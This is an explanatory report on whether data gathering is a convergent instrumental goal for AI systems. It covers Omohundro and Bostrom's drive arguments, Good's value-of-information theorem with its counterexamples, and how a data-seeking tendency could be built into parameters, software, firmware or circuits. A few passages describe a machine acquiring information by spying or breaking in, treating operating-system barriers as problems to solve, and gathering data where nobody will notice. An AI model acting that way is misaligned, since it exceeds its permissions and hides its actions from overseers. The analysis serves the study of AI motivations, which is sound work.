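# Data gathering as an instrumental goal of computing systems, and how such a drive could be built in

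## What is meant by goals, drives, data and firmware

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Many writers on artificial intelligence expect data gathering to be an instrumental goal for almost any capable machine, since a machine can usually make better choices when it knows more about its surroundings, whatever its other goals are. Engineers can also build a tendency to gather data into a machine on purpose, through its training, software or hardware. The subject draws on decision theory, machine learning, hardware engineering and the study of animal behaviour, which sometimes use different words for the same things.

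Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to houses across a river. The bridge takes 10 minutes when traffic is clear and 40 when it is jammed, which happens on half of all days. The ring road always takes 20. Without knowing the day's traffic, the robot should take the ring road, because the bridge averages 25 minutes. If it can check a traffic camera before it leaves, it can take the bridge on clear days and the ring road on the others, which lowers its average to 15 minutes.

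Quick delivery is the robot's final goal, meaning the thing it pursues for its own sake. Knowing the state of the bridge is only an instrumental goal, and on a day without parcels the robot has no reason to look. Decision theorists call the gain from looking the value of information. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the usual definition: what an agent can expect from its best decision with the information, minus what it can expect from its best decision without it. For the robot that is 5 minutes. If looking takes 1 minute, the robot should look; if it takes 6, it should just go. And if the ring road took 45 minutes, the bridge would be the better choice even in a jam, so the camera picture could not alter the route and its value would be zero. (For information that costs nothing, Good's theorem puts the case for looking in general form.)

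In this example, data are whatever the robot's sensors and network connections deliver. They become information when they change what the robot should expect. The ring road always takes 20 minutes, so a year of pictures of it is a lot of data with no bearing on any choice the robot faces.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, counts as an intelligent system anything that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whether it is built with neural networks, theorem provers or something else. A machine "wants" data only in this sense, which doesn't require it to feel anything.

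### Logging, gathering and wanting

The robot also logs its wheel speed, battery temperature and position to a memory card ten times a second, because a programmer wrote a loop that does so. Nothing in the robot evaluates whether the log is worth the space. The log may well serve a goal, but that goal belongs to someone using the robot as an instrument, such as an engineer who needs to find out why a motor failed or a company that sells maps. Phones, cars and flight recorders collect much of their data through this kind of passive recording.

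Looking at the traffic camera differs from logging because it takes time the robot could spend on other things, and the robot does it only when the benefit is worth the time. Suppose a designer gives the robot extra points for every street it has not seen before. It will detour down new streets even when this delays the parcel, and new data will be one of the things it seeks for its own sake. *The Drive for Knowledge*, by Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein, compares the human drive to make sense of things to a subsidy on activities that produce knowledge, and the extra points work the same way. Animals seem to have a similar drive. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, in remarks from 1966 that appear in a University of Oxford lecture handout, noted that animals sometimes attend to new and complex things before satisfying hunger or thirst. The extreme case is the knowledge-seeking agent, a theoretical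 construction whose only final goal is to learn about its environment.

One way to tell these cases apart is to make the data useless and see whether the system keeps gathering it. If the city permanently closes the ring road, the bridge is the only route left. The logging loop still keeps running. A robot that gathers data purely as a means stops checking the camera, since no picture could change its route. A robot with a final goal of seeing new things keeps exploring, even when it loses time or battery charge by doing so.

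The test can't reliably distinguish a habit from a goal of getting pictures for their own sake. A robot that learned over thousands of trips to check the camera may keep checking for a while after the reason has gone.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

The idea that machines with unrelated final goals would share instrumental ones comes mainly from two papers. In the earlier one, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a chess robot. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarizes the reasoning: if the goal is good chess, and more resources make for better chess, then the robot should try to get more resources. The same reasoning can be applied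 to data. If a record of the opponent's past games makes for better chess, then the robot should try to get the record.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable machine might care only about counting grains of sand. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five categories of these convergent instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources.

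Bostrom discusses information under cognitive enhancement, not as a separate item among the five. He says in a single sentence that, for similar reasons, "agents will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information". In a footnote, he defines the value of information and warns that the formal model's assumptions often fail in the real world. Most of the rest of the passage is about limits. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and an agent may prefer less knowledge where acquiring or keeping it takes time or storage. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

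Omohundro's 2008 abstract lists drives to self-improve, behave rationally, protect the system's goals and the system itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently, but it doesn't list a drive to gather information. The closest is a system's drive to model its own operation, which concerns only information about the system itself. Omohundro explained in his talk on the paper that a system has strong reason to study itself before rewriting its own code, because the change affects everything it will do afterwards.

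Omohundro also discusses facts about the outside world in his other texts, under various headings. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, treats memory as a matter of efficiency. He argues that the sole purpose of a memory is to improve later decisions, so a system should keep in full what it learned about tigers but may drop an experience that will never recur. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, groups information with resources and expects systems to acquire it "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors".

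Others gave data gathering its own heading. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, lists "learning about the world" separately among strategies it credits to writers such as Omohundro and Bostrom. This is a fair reading of both men, but it makes their case for data look more developed than it was. The difference matters because information is not useful in the same way as energy or matter. Extra energy is useful to nearly any project, whereas a fact is useful as a means only if it bears on a decision the agent still has to make. An argument that almost every agent wants more energy therefore does not apply to data without further support.

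Both papers also rely on reasoning about hypothetical machines and report no experiments, and the framework has been criticized. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looked for weaknesses in it from four angles, including moral realism and how messy human motives are.

The word "convergent" is loose, but Arbital proposes a more precise definition. It considers every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could score outcomes and run in a reasonable time, and the best plan an agent could find under each scoring rule. A class of plans, such as "learn about the world", is convergent if at least 90% of those best plans seem to fall into it. Nobody can carry out this count, and Arbital acknowledges that the 90% is arbitrary. Still, the definition makes clear that convergence is a claim about most goals and allows exceptions.

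"Drive" causes more trouble. Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge that people feel and sometimes resist. He pointed out that nobody would speak of a human drive to file tax returns, though filing them helps with most of the things people want. Arbital similarly notes that everyone on a plane bought a ticket, but this doesn't mean that passengers have an urge to buy tickets. In the same way, a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would judge each fact by how useful it was for making them, and would need no curiosity. Humans do have a separate drive of curiosity, which Arbital traces to natural selection. It seems best to use "drive" broadly, for any lasting tendency to act in a certain way, and to state in each case whether the system reasoned its way to the tendency, learned it, or had it built in at the factory.

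### Reward, policy and world model

Omohundro and Bostrom mostly took the final goal as given. In practice, somebody has to put that goal into the machine. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning closest to this subject, this is done through reward, a number that the learning system receives after each step as a grade for that step. The delivery robot might get minus 1 for every minute on the road and plus 100 for each parcel delivered to the right door.

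A policy is the rule the system uses to turn what it observes into actions. For example, part of a policy might be "If the camera shows a jam, take the ring road." In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters or weights.

Some systems also have an internal world model, which they use to predict the results of an action, such as how long crossing the bridge will take at eight on a Monday morning. Omohundro describes the rational agent of economic theory as using such a model repeatedly. The agent considers its possible actions, predicts their consequences, takes the action that best serves its goals, and corrects the model based on what happens. He stresses that such an agent keeps its preferences separate from its beliefs. New data normally change only the beliefs.

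Reward and goal are easily confused. Suppose that a chess robot counts its wins in a register, a small piece of memory. If its goal is to win games, the register is only a record. Omohundro observed that a robot whose goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible can increase it without playing chess. Similarly, rewarding a system for new camera images is not quite the same as rewarding it for learning about roads.

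Rewards can come from sources other than the task. A curiosity bonus is a reward that the agent computes internally for novelty, surprise or learning, in addition to any reward from the task. An innate reward is a reward or punishment signal that exists before any learning, built into an animal by evolution or into a machine by a designer.

During training, an algorithm uses rewards to adjust the system's parameters, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. When the system later runs, its parameters usually stay fixed, and there may be no reward signal. The robot can still gather data in this state. It looks at the camera, keeps the picture in working memory for the trip and uses it to choose a route, all without changing its parameters. A running system may therefore keep seeking data after the rewards have stopped, because training left that tendency in its policy. Some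 systems continue to learn in use, and new observations can also change their policies.

### From software down to circuits

A designer who wants the robot to gather data can build that tendency into any of several places, which differ mainly in how hard they are to change later.

| Layer | What it does in the robot | What it takes to change |
|---|---|---|
| Learned parameters | Determine how the policy and the world model behave | More training |
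| Application software | Plans routes, calculates the reward | New code from a programmer, usually sent over the network |
| Operating system | Shares out memory, processor time and access to devices | An update with administrator rights, often a restart |
| Firmware | Starts the main computer; runs the camera and the motor controllers | A special update, often one with the manufacturer's digital signature; a failed update can disable the part |
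| Read-only memory | Holds the very first instructions a chip carries out | A replacement chip |
| Fixed circuits | Add numbers, compare a voltage with a threshold | A new chip design, a production run and a physical swap |

Firmware is the low-level software that a device stores in its own memory to run its hardware. Most owners never see it and manufacturers seldom change it, though on many devices they can. The categories in the table are not sharply separated. Some chips, known as field-programmable gate arrays, contain circuits that an engineer can rearrange by loading a file, so their hardware is about as easy to change as firmware.

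In this report, a feature is "hardwired" if the system's own learning cannot change it, even if it is implemented in software. A reward formula in ordinary application software is therefore hardwired if training changes only the parameters and the robot cannot edit its own code. The same formula may not be hardwired in a system that can write and run programs. Omohundro thought that a capable machine with reason to modify itself would treat operating-system barriers "as problems to solve", and might build a separate agent to do what it could not do itself. The lower layers offer more protection against such a system, but a circuit that rewards new camera images can still be fooled by any person or machine that can put a screen in front of the lens.

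With these terms defined, three questions remain. Is data gathering a convergent instrumental goal, and what are the exceptions? How could a drive to gather data arise in training, or how could designers build it into software, firmware or silicon? Can a machine learn to seek some things and avoid others if it starts without the innate rewards that animals have?

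## Why free information helps a decision-maker, and when it does not

The case for data gathering as an instrumental goal starts with a 1967 proof by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He showed that, under a few conditions, an agent facing a single choice never expects to lose by making a free observation first, and expects to gain if the observation might change its choice. The agent in Good's proof maximizes expected utility, which means it averages how good each act's possible results are, giving likelier results more weight, and takes the act with the highest average.

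Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells it with Ayer's example of a bet on a horse. A bettor could work out the horse's chances from the single fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. According to the theory of probability that Ayer was criticizing, both figures are correct, each for its own evidence, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the second. Good's practical answer was that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to win at least as much as one who uses less.

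He wasn't the first to see this. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a version in 1931 that dealt with repeated bets. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar proof in a two-page note that stayed unpublished for decades, and the statistician L. J. Savage proved a form of the theorem in a 1954 book. To illustrate the theorem, Torsell imagines a bag of coins that are fair on average, though the red ones land heads 80% of the time and the blue ones 30%. A bettor who sees each coin's colour before the toss can pick a suitable bet for each colour, and can still place the bet that looked best before the colour was known.

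### Two roads and a sensor

Suppose the delivery robot has to choose between two roads. Road A is open with probability 0.6, and a trip on it is worth 10 if the road is open and 0 if it is closed. A trip on road B is always worth 5. If the robot has to choose immediately, it should take road A, which is worth 6 on average.

If it could find out for certain whether road A is open, it would take A on the 60% of days when A is open and B on the rest, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. Perfect information is therefore worth 2, and no data about the roads can be worth more.

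Real sensors make mistakes. A roadside sensor might show the correct state of road A 80% of the time, whether the road is open or closed. It would then show "open" on 56% of days (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), and on those days the probability that road A is open is 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86. On the other 44% of days it would show "closed", and the probability that road A is open drops to 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27. The table gives the expected value of each road after each reading.

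| | Sensor shows "open" (56% of days) | Sensor shows "closed" (44% of days) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road A | 8.57 | 2.73 | 6 |
| Road B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Better road for that reading | 8.57 | 5 | 7 |

The sensor raises the robot's expected payoff from 6 to 7, so the robot should take a reading if doing so reduces the payoff by less than 1. Otherwise it should take road A without a reading.

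The sensor helps only on average. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) stresses this point about the theorem in general. On 12% of days, road A is open but the sensor shows "closed", so the robot gets 5 instead of 10, which lowers its daily average by 0.6. On 32% of days, the sensor correctly keeps the robot off a closed road, so it gets 5 instead of nothing, which raises the average by 1.6. The net gain is 1 per day.

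A sensor can carry information and still be worthless. If the robot always follows a sensor that is right a fraction *q* of the time, it can expect 3 + 5*q*. At 60% accuracy that is 6, exactly what the robot gets without looking. When this sensor reads "closed", the chance that road A is open falls to one half. Road A is then still as good as road B, so the robot gains nothing by switching. Information is also worth little when the robot is already nearly certain. If road A were open on 99% of days, even perfect information would be worth only 0.05.

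### The proof

Good's proof applies the reasoning in the table to any number of acts and readings. Let P(e) be the probability that an observation has result e, and V(a, e) be the expected utility of act a once the agent has learned e.

An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for all the results. The value of an act is the average of its row in the table, so the agent takes the row with the highest average:

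> Value of choosing now = maxₐ Σₑ P(e) V(a, e)

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result. It takes the highest entry in each column, and its expectation beforehand is the average of those entries:

> Value of looking first = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ V(a, e)

Let a\* be the best act for an agent choosing at once. In every column, the highest entry is at least as large as the entry for a\*, because a\* is one of the candidates. Averaging across columns preserves this, so the average of the maxima is never below the maximum of the averages, and looking first is never worse. The two values are equal only if a\* would still be among the best acts after every result that could occur.

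Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize total income. It could impose the best single tax system on the whole country or the best system for each state separately. The second policy can't do worse, because the best national system is still available in each state.

Ramsey made the same point with a curve, which Skyrms reproduces from the manuscript in *The Value of Knowledge*. In the road example, the curve would show the value of the robot's best choice against the probability that road A is open. It stays flat at 5 until the probability reaches one half, because road B is the better choice up to there, and then climbs to 10. A sensor reading moves the robot's belief from 0.6 either up to 0.86 or down to 0.27, and these two beliefs, weighted by how often they occur, average 0.6. Since the curve only bends upwards, the weighted average of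 its heights at the two new beliefs can't be below its height at 0.6.

This second way of seeing the theorem also covers evidence that does not arrive as a definite statement such as "the sensor shows 'open'". A camera image of a wet road in poor light, for example, may shift a system's beliefs without making anything certain. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds so long as the agent trusts the coming change. This means that, given that it will end up believing something to a certain degree, it should believe it to that degree now. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the result to evidence in the form of likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a reading is under one hypothesis than under another. Engineers often describe noisy sensors this way.

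Good applied the theorem to data that an agent already has, as well as to new observations. According to Torsell, Good argued that existing evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. This is almost literally true for a computer, since a file on its disk can't influence a decision until a program reads it.

### What the agent must be like

Skyrms sets out the proof's assumptions. Gathering the information must take no money or time and must not cause the agent to lose other opportunities. It must also not affect how well any of the acts would turn out. The agent must update by conditionalization: after learning e, it gives each hypothesis the probability it previously gave that hypothesis on the supposition that e is true. It must then choose the act with the highest expected utility. It must also be certain beforehand that it will update and choose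 in this way.

Ahmed and Salow point out that the possible observations must also form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true and the agent learns which. This condition is easier to overlook. The sensor in the example meets it, because "open" and "closed" can't both appear.

If all these conditions hold, the theorem is indisputable. Since 1967, researchers have mostly looked for cases in which one of them fails.

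### When looking changes what happens

Some observations destroy the thing observed. Skyrms takes an example from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the match is needed, he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little earlier to check. Similarly, an engineer who tests a fuse by blowing it can no longer use that fuse.

Knowledge can also spoil an outcome without physically changing anything. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adapts a case called Crime Novel from Bradley and Steele. A reader can choose between a crime novel and a biography, and she prefers the novel for its suspense. She can first read a summary that names the villain, but then the novel would bore her and she would choose the biography, so she does better not to read the summary. Bradley and Steele don't count this against the theorem, since information that makes an outcome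 less enjoyable isn't free. A commenter on Schwarz's post similarly suggested that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one. These replies save the theorem by narrowing it, so that an observation counts as free only if the agent doesn't mind having made it.

Other cases involve someone who predicts whether the agent will look. In Schwarz's Rain, the agent can take a black box or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. The weather has nothing to do with the boxes. But a reliable predictor put 1 dollar in the black box if she predicted that the agent would look, and 2 dollars in the white box if she predicted that it would not. The agent thinks both predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box and expects 1 dollar. If it looks, it becomes confident that she predicted this and takes the black box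 instead. Before looking, it therefore expects only 50 cents from doing so. By looking, the agent learns both whether it is raining and that it looked. Schwarz concludes that the case violates the requirement that the probability of what one learns should not depend on one's own choice.

In his Middle Knowledge case, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no evidence favouring either, and has put 1 dollar in that box. A bystander who saw her do it offers the agent a note saying which box has the money, and the agent is 90% confident that the note is correct. The agent is sure to get the dollar without the note, but if it reads the note, it will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. Good's proof assumes that choosing now is worth only as much as whichever single box looks best. In this case choosing now is worth more than that, because the agent may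 have no idea which box holds the dollar and will still get it by choosing unaided.

Both of these cases use causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about. Evidential decision theory instead values an act by how good the news would be that one had done it, and it conflicts with Good's theorem in a variant of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds 1,000 dollars. An opaque box holds 1,000,000 dollars if a good predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. An evidential agent normally takes only the opaque box, since doing so is a sign that the million is there. In the variant, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. If it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, because doing so then gets it an extra 1,000 dollars. But looking and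 then taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty, so the agent declines to look. The case violates the condition that looking should be independent of the state of the world, at least as an evidential theorist understands independence. Skyrms argued that the theorem survives in causal decision theory. Schwarz finds that argument unconvincing, partly because of Rain and Middle Knowledge.

Ordinary people and organizations also respond to what others know, even without special powers of prediction. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that such responses can make acquiring information harmful. Suppose one haulage firm uses a north road and another uses a south road, and exactly one of the roads is open each day. The firm whose road is open earns 10, and the other earns nothing. Each evening the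 firms agree to split the next day's earnings equally, so both are certain of 5. Now suppose the northern firm could find out before the agreement which road will be open, and the southern firm could see it doing so. The southern firm would refuse to share, because the northern firm would only want to share on days when its own road was closed. Each firm would then have an even chance of 10 or nothing. If each needs at least 5 a day to stay in business, both are much worse off because the northern firm could get this information, even though it was free.

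The damage in this example comes from the southern firm knowing that the northern firm looked. A secret look would have helped the northern firm and hurt the southern firm. Good's theorem covers an agent that faces a road or a sensor, which behaves the same whatever the agent knows. It doesn't automatically extend to an agent that faces other agents.

### When the agent misreads what it sees

Ahmed and Salow base the first of their two counterexamples on an unmarked clock. Its single hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can only place the hand to within one position, so if it points at 53, they learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

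Before looking, the observer can buy either of two bets for 60 cents each. ODD pays 1 dollar if the hand is at an odd number, and EVEN pays 1 dollar if it is at an even number. Each is worth 50 cents on average, so the observer should buy neither. Now suppose the observer looks while the hand is at 53. Two of the three remaining positions are even, so EVEN seems to have a two in three chance of winning and to be worth about 67 cents. The observer buys it and loses. The same happens whenever the hand is at an odd number. When it is at an even number, the observer buys ODD and loses. Looking therefore leads to a sure loss of 60 cents, and the observer can work this out before looking.

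The glance gives the evidence "52, 53 or 54" only when the hand is at 53, but the observer can't use this to infer the hand's position, because in this example the observer doesn't know exactly which evidence the glance gave. If the hand is at 53, the observer can't rule out that it is at 52, where the evidence would have been "51, 52 or 53". The possible pieces of evidence overlap, so they don't form a partition.

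Many philosophers reject this description and hold that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow don't claim to settle the matter, but reply that if Good's theorem depends on a disputed theory of perception, it isn't the platitude it seems to be. They also discuss the objection that a glance would leave the observer favouring the middle position. An observer who gave 80% to the true position and 10% to each neighbour would make the right bet and should look. Ahmed and Salow agree, but point out that a losing pair of bets exists whenever each neighbour gets more than 25%, as it would for someone who guesses right one time in three and is never off by more than one.

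For a computer, the clock is a less serious worry than ordinary faults such as taking a signal at face value. Ahmed and Salow distinguish their clock from such faults, which the economist John Geanakoplos had already shown to defeat Good's theorem. A program that reads a dial usually gets a number, and different numbers exclude each other. If the program also knows how the sensor produces those numbers, it can calculate the right odds for each one, and the theorem applies. It repeats the clock observer's mistake only if it converts a reading of 53 into the range 52 to 54 and then treats the three positions as equally likely.

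Some agents can foresee that they will process information badly. Skyrms mentions Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would make him stop believing the rocks were dangerous, so he arranged to block the input and to prevent himself from acting on it. Skyrms also imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the worst available act. In a recent survey of these failures, *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye proposes a repair and adds that too much evidence may cloud an agent's judgment. In all these cases the agent fails to update by conditionalization or fails to choose well afterwards. An agent that knows this about itself may be right to refuse the information.

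An agent that doesn't know its sensor is faulty can do worse by using it than by ignoring it. Suppose the robot trusts the roadside sensor to be right 80% of the time, but the sensor has broken and is right only half the time. The robot still expects 7 from following it, but will average 5.5, less than the 6 it would get by ignoring the sensor. If the sensor is wired backwards and is always wrong, the average falls to 3. Good's theorem still holds in these cases, because it only concerns what the agent expects given its own beliefs. It doesn't guarantee that an agent with mistaken beliefs about its sensors will do at least as well on average by using them.

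### When the agent does not maximize a single average

Good's agent gives every possibility one exact probability. Many philosophers think this requirement is too strict and that a reasonable agent may have a range of probabilities instead. Bradley and Steele show how an agent with such a range can end up paying to avoid free evidence.

Two urns contain 10 marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and 10 are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin will select an urn, and someone will draw a marble from it. The agent may take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the coin toss, the probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1 and the agent should take it. If the agent first learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black spreads from one half to the whole range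 from 0 to 1, because that urn may hold any number of black marbles from 0 to 10. The bet's expected value then spreads from 1 to the whole range from −1 to 3.

The agent's choice then depends on its rule for making decisions under such a range of probabilities. One cautious rule, gamma-maximin, compares options by their lowest expected value. Under this rule, the agent would refuse the bet after learning the urn and get 0. Without learning the urn, it would take the bet and expect 1. It should therefore pay any amount below 1 to avoid finding out. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option is better on every probability in the range. They prove that this rule may allow an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it to. They count this in the rule's favour, since they find it hard to imagine how money spent on avoiding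 evidence could be well spent.

An agent with exact probabilities may also refuse evidence if it gives extra weight to the worst results, a form of risk aversion discussed in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019). Valuing the second thousand dollars less than the first is not enough, because the utilities in Good's proof already allow for that. The paper's example is a lottery with 100 tickets. The safe option pays 1,000 dollars whatever the ticket. The risky option pays nothing for ticket 1, 2,000 dollars for tickets 2 to 11, and 1,000 dollars for the rest. The risky option pays 1,090 dollars on average, yet many people choose the safe one. Many of the same people reverse their choice if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, although that change affects both options equally. This pattern is called the Allais paradox, and no assignment of utilities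 to money can account for both choices.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a theory that can. Her agent starts from the worst result of an option and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much. If the weight equals the chance, the total is ordinary expected utility. A risk-avoiding agent might use the square of the chance instead. Such an agent values the risky option at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000, or about 990 dollars, so it prefers the safe 1,000.

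Suppose the agent can first find out, for free, whether its ticket is one of the first 11. If it is, the risky option becomes worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653 dollars, and the agent will switch to it. If it isn't, both options pay the same. So finding out amounts to choosing the risky option, which the agent currently ranks below the safe one. It should therefore refuse the information, and would even pay almost 10 dollars not to have it. The premise that fails here is that the agent maximizes expected utility. Campbell-Moore and Salow credit the economist Peter Wakker with proving in 1988 that every theory that permits this kind of risk-avoidance also leads to refusals of free evidence.

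Critics conclude that such preferences are irrational, since a cunning bookmaker could charge these agents for keeping information from them. Defenders reply, as Ahmed and Salow report, that such bookmakers hardly exist, and that the agent can't really get its preferred gamble for free, because it would change its mind after learning. Evidence can also mislead, and an agent that especially dislikes being misled may reasonably give this danger more weight than Good's agent does. Neither side has a decisive argument, but the dispute matters little for most learning systems, because designers usually build them to score well on average, which gives them no reason to refuse free data on these grounds. A designer who programs a machine to guard against the worst case, however, should expect it to turn down free data occasionally.

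### Letting the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that still holds in the clock and Allais cases. They argue that an agent should make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free, whether or not it ever learns the answer.

In the road example, a robot that can find out whether road A is open would choose among four plans: take A in either case, take B in either case, take A if it is open and B if it is closed, or the reverse. The first two plans are the robot's original options, so the best of the four can't be worse than the better of those two. The proof needs little else. The agent has to rank its options consistently, but it doesn't have to maximize expected utility or perceive anything.

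The robot could put the third plan into effect without learning anything. Suppose the road authority installs a gate at the fork that steers every vehicle onto road B whenever road A is closed. A robot that drives up to the gate gets the full 8, the same as with perfect information, without gathering any data. Ahmed and Salow give a similar example of a computer that places a bet according to a fact that the bettor can't observe and may never learn.

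On this account, looking before choosing is a good idea only when it achieves such a dependence. Getting from the weaker principle back to Good's theorem requires two further assumptions. Every observation must fully answer some question, and choosing after learning the answer must lead to the same result as choosing a plan in advance. The clock case violates the first assumption. A glance makes the bet depend on the hand's position, but in the worst possible pattern, since the observer buys ODD exactly when the hand is at an even number. The Allais case violates the second, because the agent abandons its plan after learning the answer.

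Ye responds to this second failure with a stronger repair. An agent that is resolute, meaning that it will carry out whichever plan looked best beforehand even if its preferences change on the way, always does at least as well with more evidence as with less. The result covers the choice between two sources as well as the choice between looking and not looking. Suppose one weather forecast is 90% reliable and another is 80% reliable. Anyone who has the better forecast can imitate the worse one by going against it at random one time in eight. The better forecast therefore allows every plan that the worse one does, and some others.

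Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would be resolute. Many think an agent should predict its own later choices and plan around them, as Ulysses did, instead of assuming that it will stick to a plan. This is less of a problem for machines than for people, because a programmer can fix in advance what a device will do for each possible reading.

The weaker principle somewhat reduces the case for a data-gathering drive. An agent benefits when its acts suit its circumstances. Data are the most flexible means to this, because an agent can use them for choices that nobody foresaw. But where somebody can foresee the choice, a gate or a safety valve may work just as well.

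### Which exceptions a machine would meet

In real systems, information is never entirely free. The sensor reading was worth 1, so the robot should give up no more than that for it in money, battery charge or time. The value of further readings follows no simple pattern. If the sensor's errors are independent, a second reading adds only 0.16, because two readings that disagree cancel out. A third adds 0.32, because it breaks ties. Suppose each reading uses 0.2 worth of resources and the robot has to order them in advance. A second reading alone isn't worth taking, but the second and third together are, because they add 0.48 and use only 0.4. In practice, a sensor that was wrong once because of fog will probably be wrong again a moment later, which makes the extra readings worth less than this.

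Delay can also do harm, sometimes more than the resources spent on any single reading. Skyrms imagines an agent that always has some free information available and can always postpone its choice a little longer. If it followed Good's advice at every step, it would never act. Each delay looks harmless, but the policy as a whole violates the condition that the agent makes a choice after looking. A machine with a live data feed is in much the same position because another update is always coming, so it needs a deadline or a penalty for waiting. Skyrms also points out that computation uses real resources, and working out whether more data would be worth gathering is itself a computation.

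Programs will also often misread data. Sensors drift, files contain errors, and a program's estimate of its own sensors' accuracy may be out of date. People sometimes tamper with the data. Having the data is usually still better than not having it, but these problems make it worth some effort to check the source, which means gathering more data about its reliability.

When a system works among people or other programs, they may notice it gathering information and react in ways that hurt it. A website may raise its prices for a customer who keeps checking them, and a server may block a program that scans it for open connections. The system therefore has to consider what its information gathering reveals, and it may do better by looking less or by looking where nobody will notice.

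The remaining exceptions are rarer. Few machines will face boxes that someone filled according to a prediction of their behaviour. This is more plausible for software than for people, though, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it beforehand to see what it does. Overlapping evidence, as in the clock case, should seldom be a problem for a system that records its readings properly, and the urn and lottery cases arise only if designers choose unusual decision rules.

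Better hardware also weakens only some of the common exceptions. As sensors, storage and processing become cheaper, a smaller expected benefit is enough to justify looking. When road A is open on 99% of days, perfect information is worth only 0.05, but a machine that loses only 0.01 by getting it should still do so. Cheaper hardware does not fix a sensor that someone has tampered with, or stop a rival from watching what the machine looks at.

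## Why agents with very different goals would all want data

Good's proof considers a single agent, but it holds whatever that agent wants. A robot that delivers parcels and a robot that counts grains of sand can both look at free data and then do what they would have done anyway, so neither should expect to lose by looking. But for data gathering to be a convergent instrumental goal, data would have to help agents with most goals, and help them enough that they would seek it even when it isn't free.

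The road example gives a first idea of how often this happens. Only the robot's goal changes in the table. Road A is still open with probability 0.6, and the sensor is still right 80% of the time.

| The robot's goal | Expected value without a reading | With the 80% sensor | With perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver parcels: 10 on road A if it is open, 5 on road B | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Photograph closures: 10 on road A if it is closed, 5 on road B | 5 | 6 | 7 |
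| Deliver parcels: 10 on road A if it is open, 9 on road B | 9 | 9 | 9.6 |
| Repaint road B: nothing on road A, 5 on road B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first two robots want opposite things from road A, yet each gains 1 from the same sensor. The third makes the same deliveries as the first, but road B is now worth 9. Road A is the better choice only if the robot is more than 90% sure that it is open, and an "open" reading makes it only 86% sure. The robot therefore takes road B whatever the sensor shows, so the reading is worth nothing. The sensor would have to be right more than six times in seven to be useful. The fourth robot has no use for any fact about road A. If a reading used up 0.5, the first two robots would take it and the other two would not.

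### Goals drawn at random

Four invented goals can't show what most goals are like. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) makes the question precise by imagining an agent whose goal is drawn at random. The agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in one of a fixed list of outcomes. A strategy states what the agent will do at every choice it might face. Each strategy gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. At any point in the tree, the agent can bring about a certain set of lotteries. In his simplest sense of power, one point is more powerful than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more.

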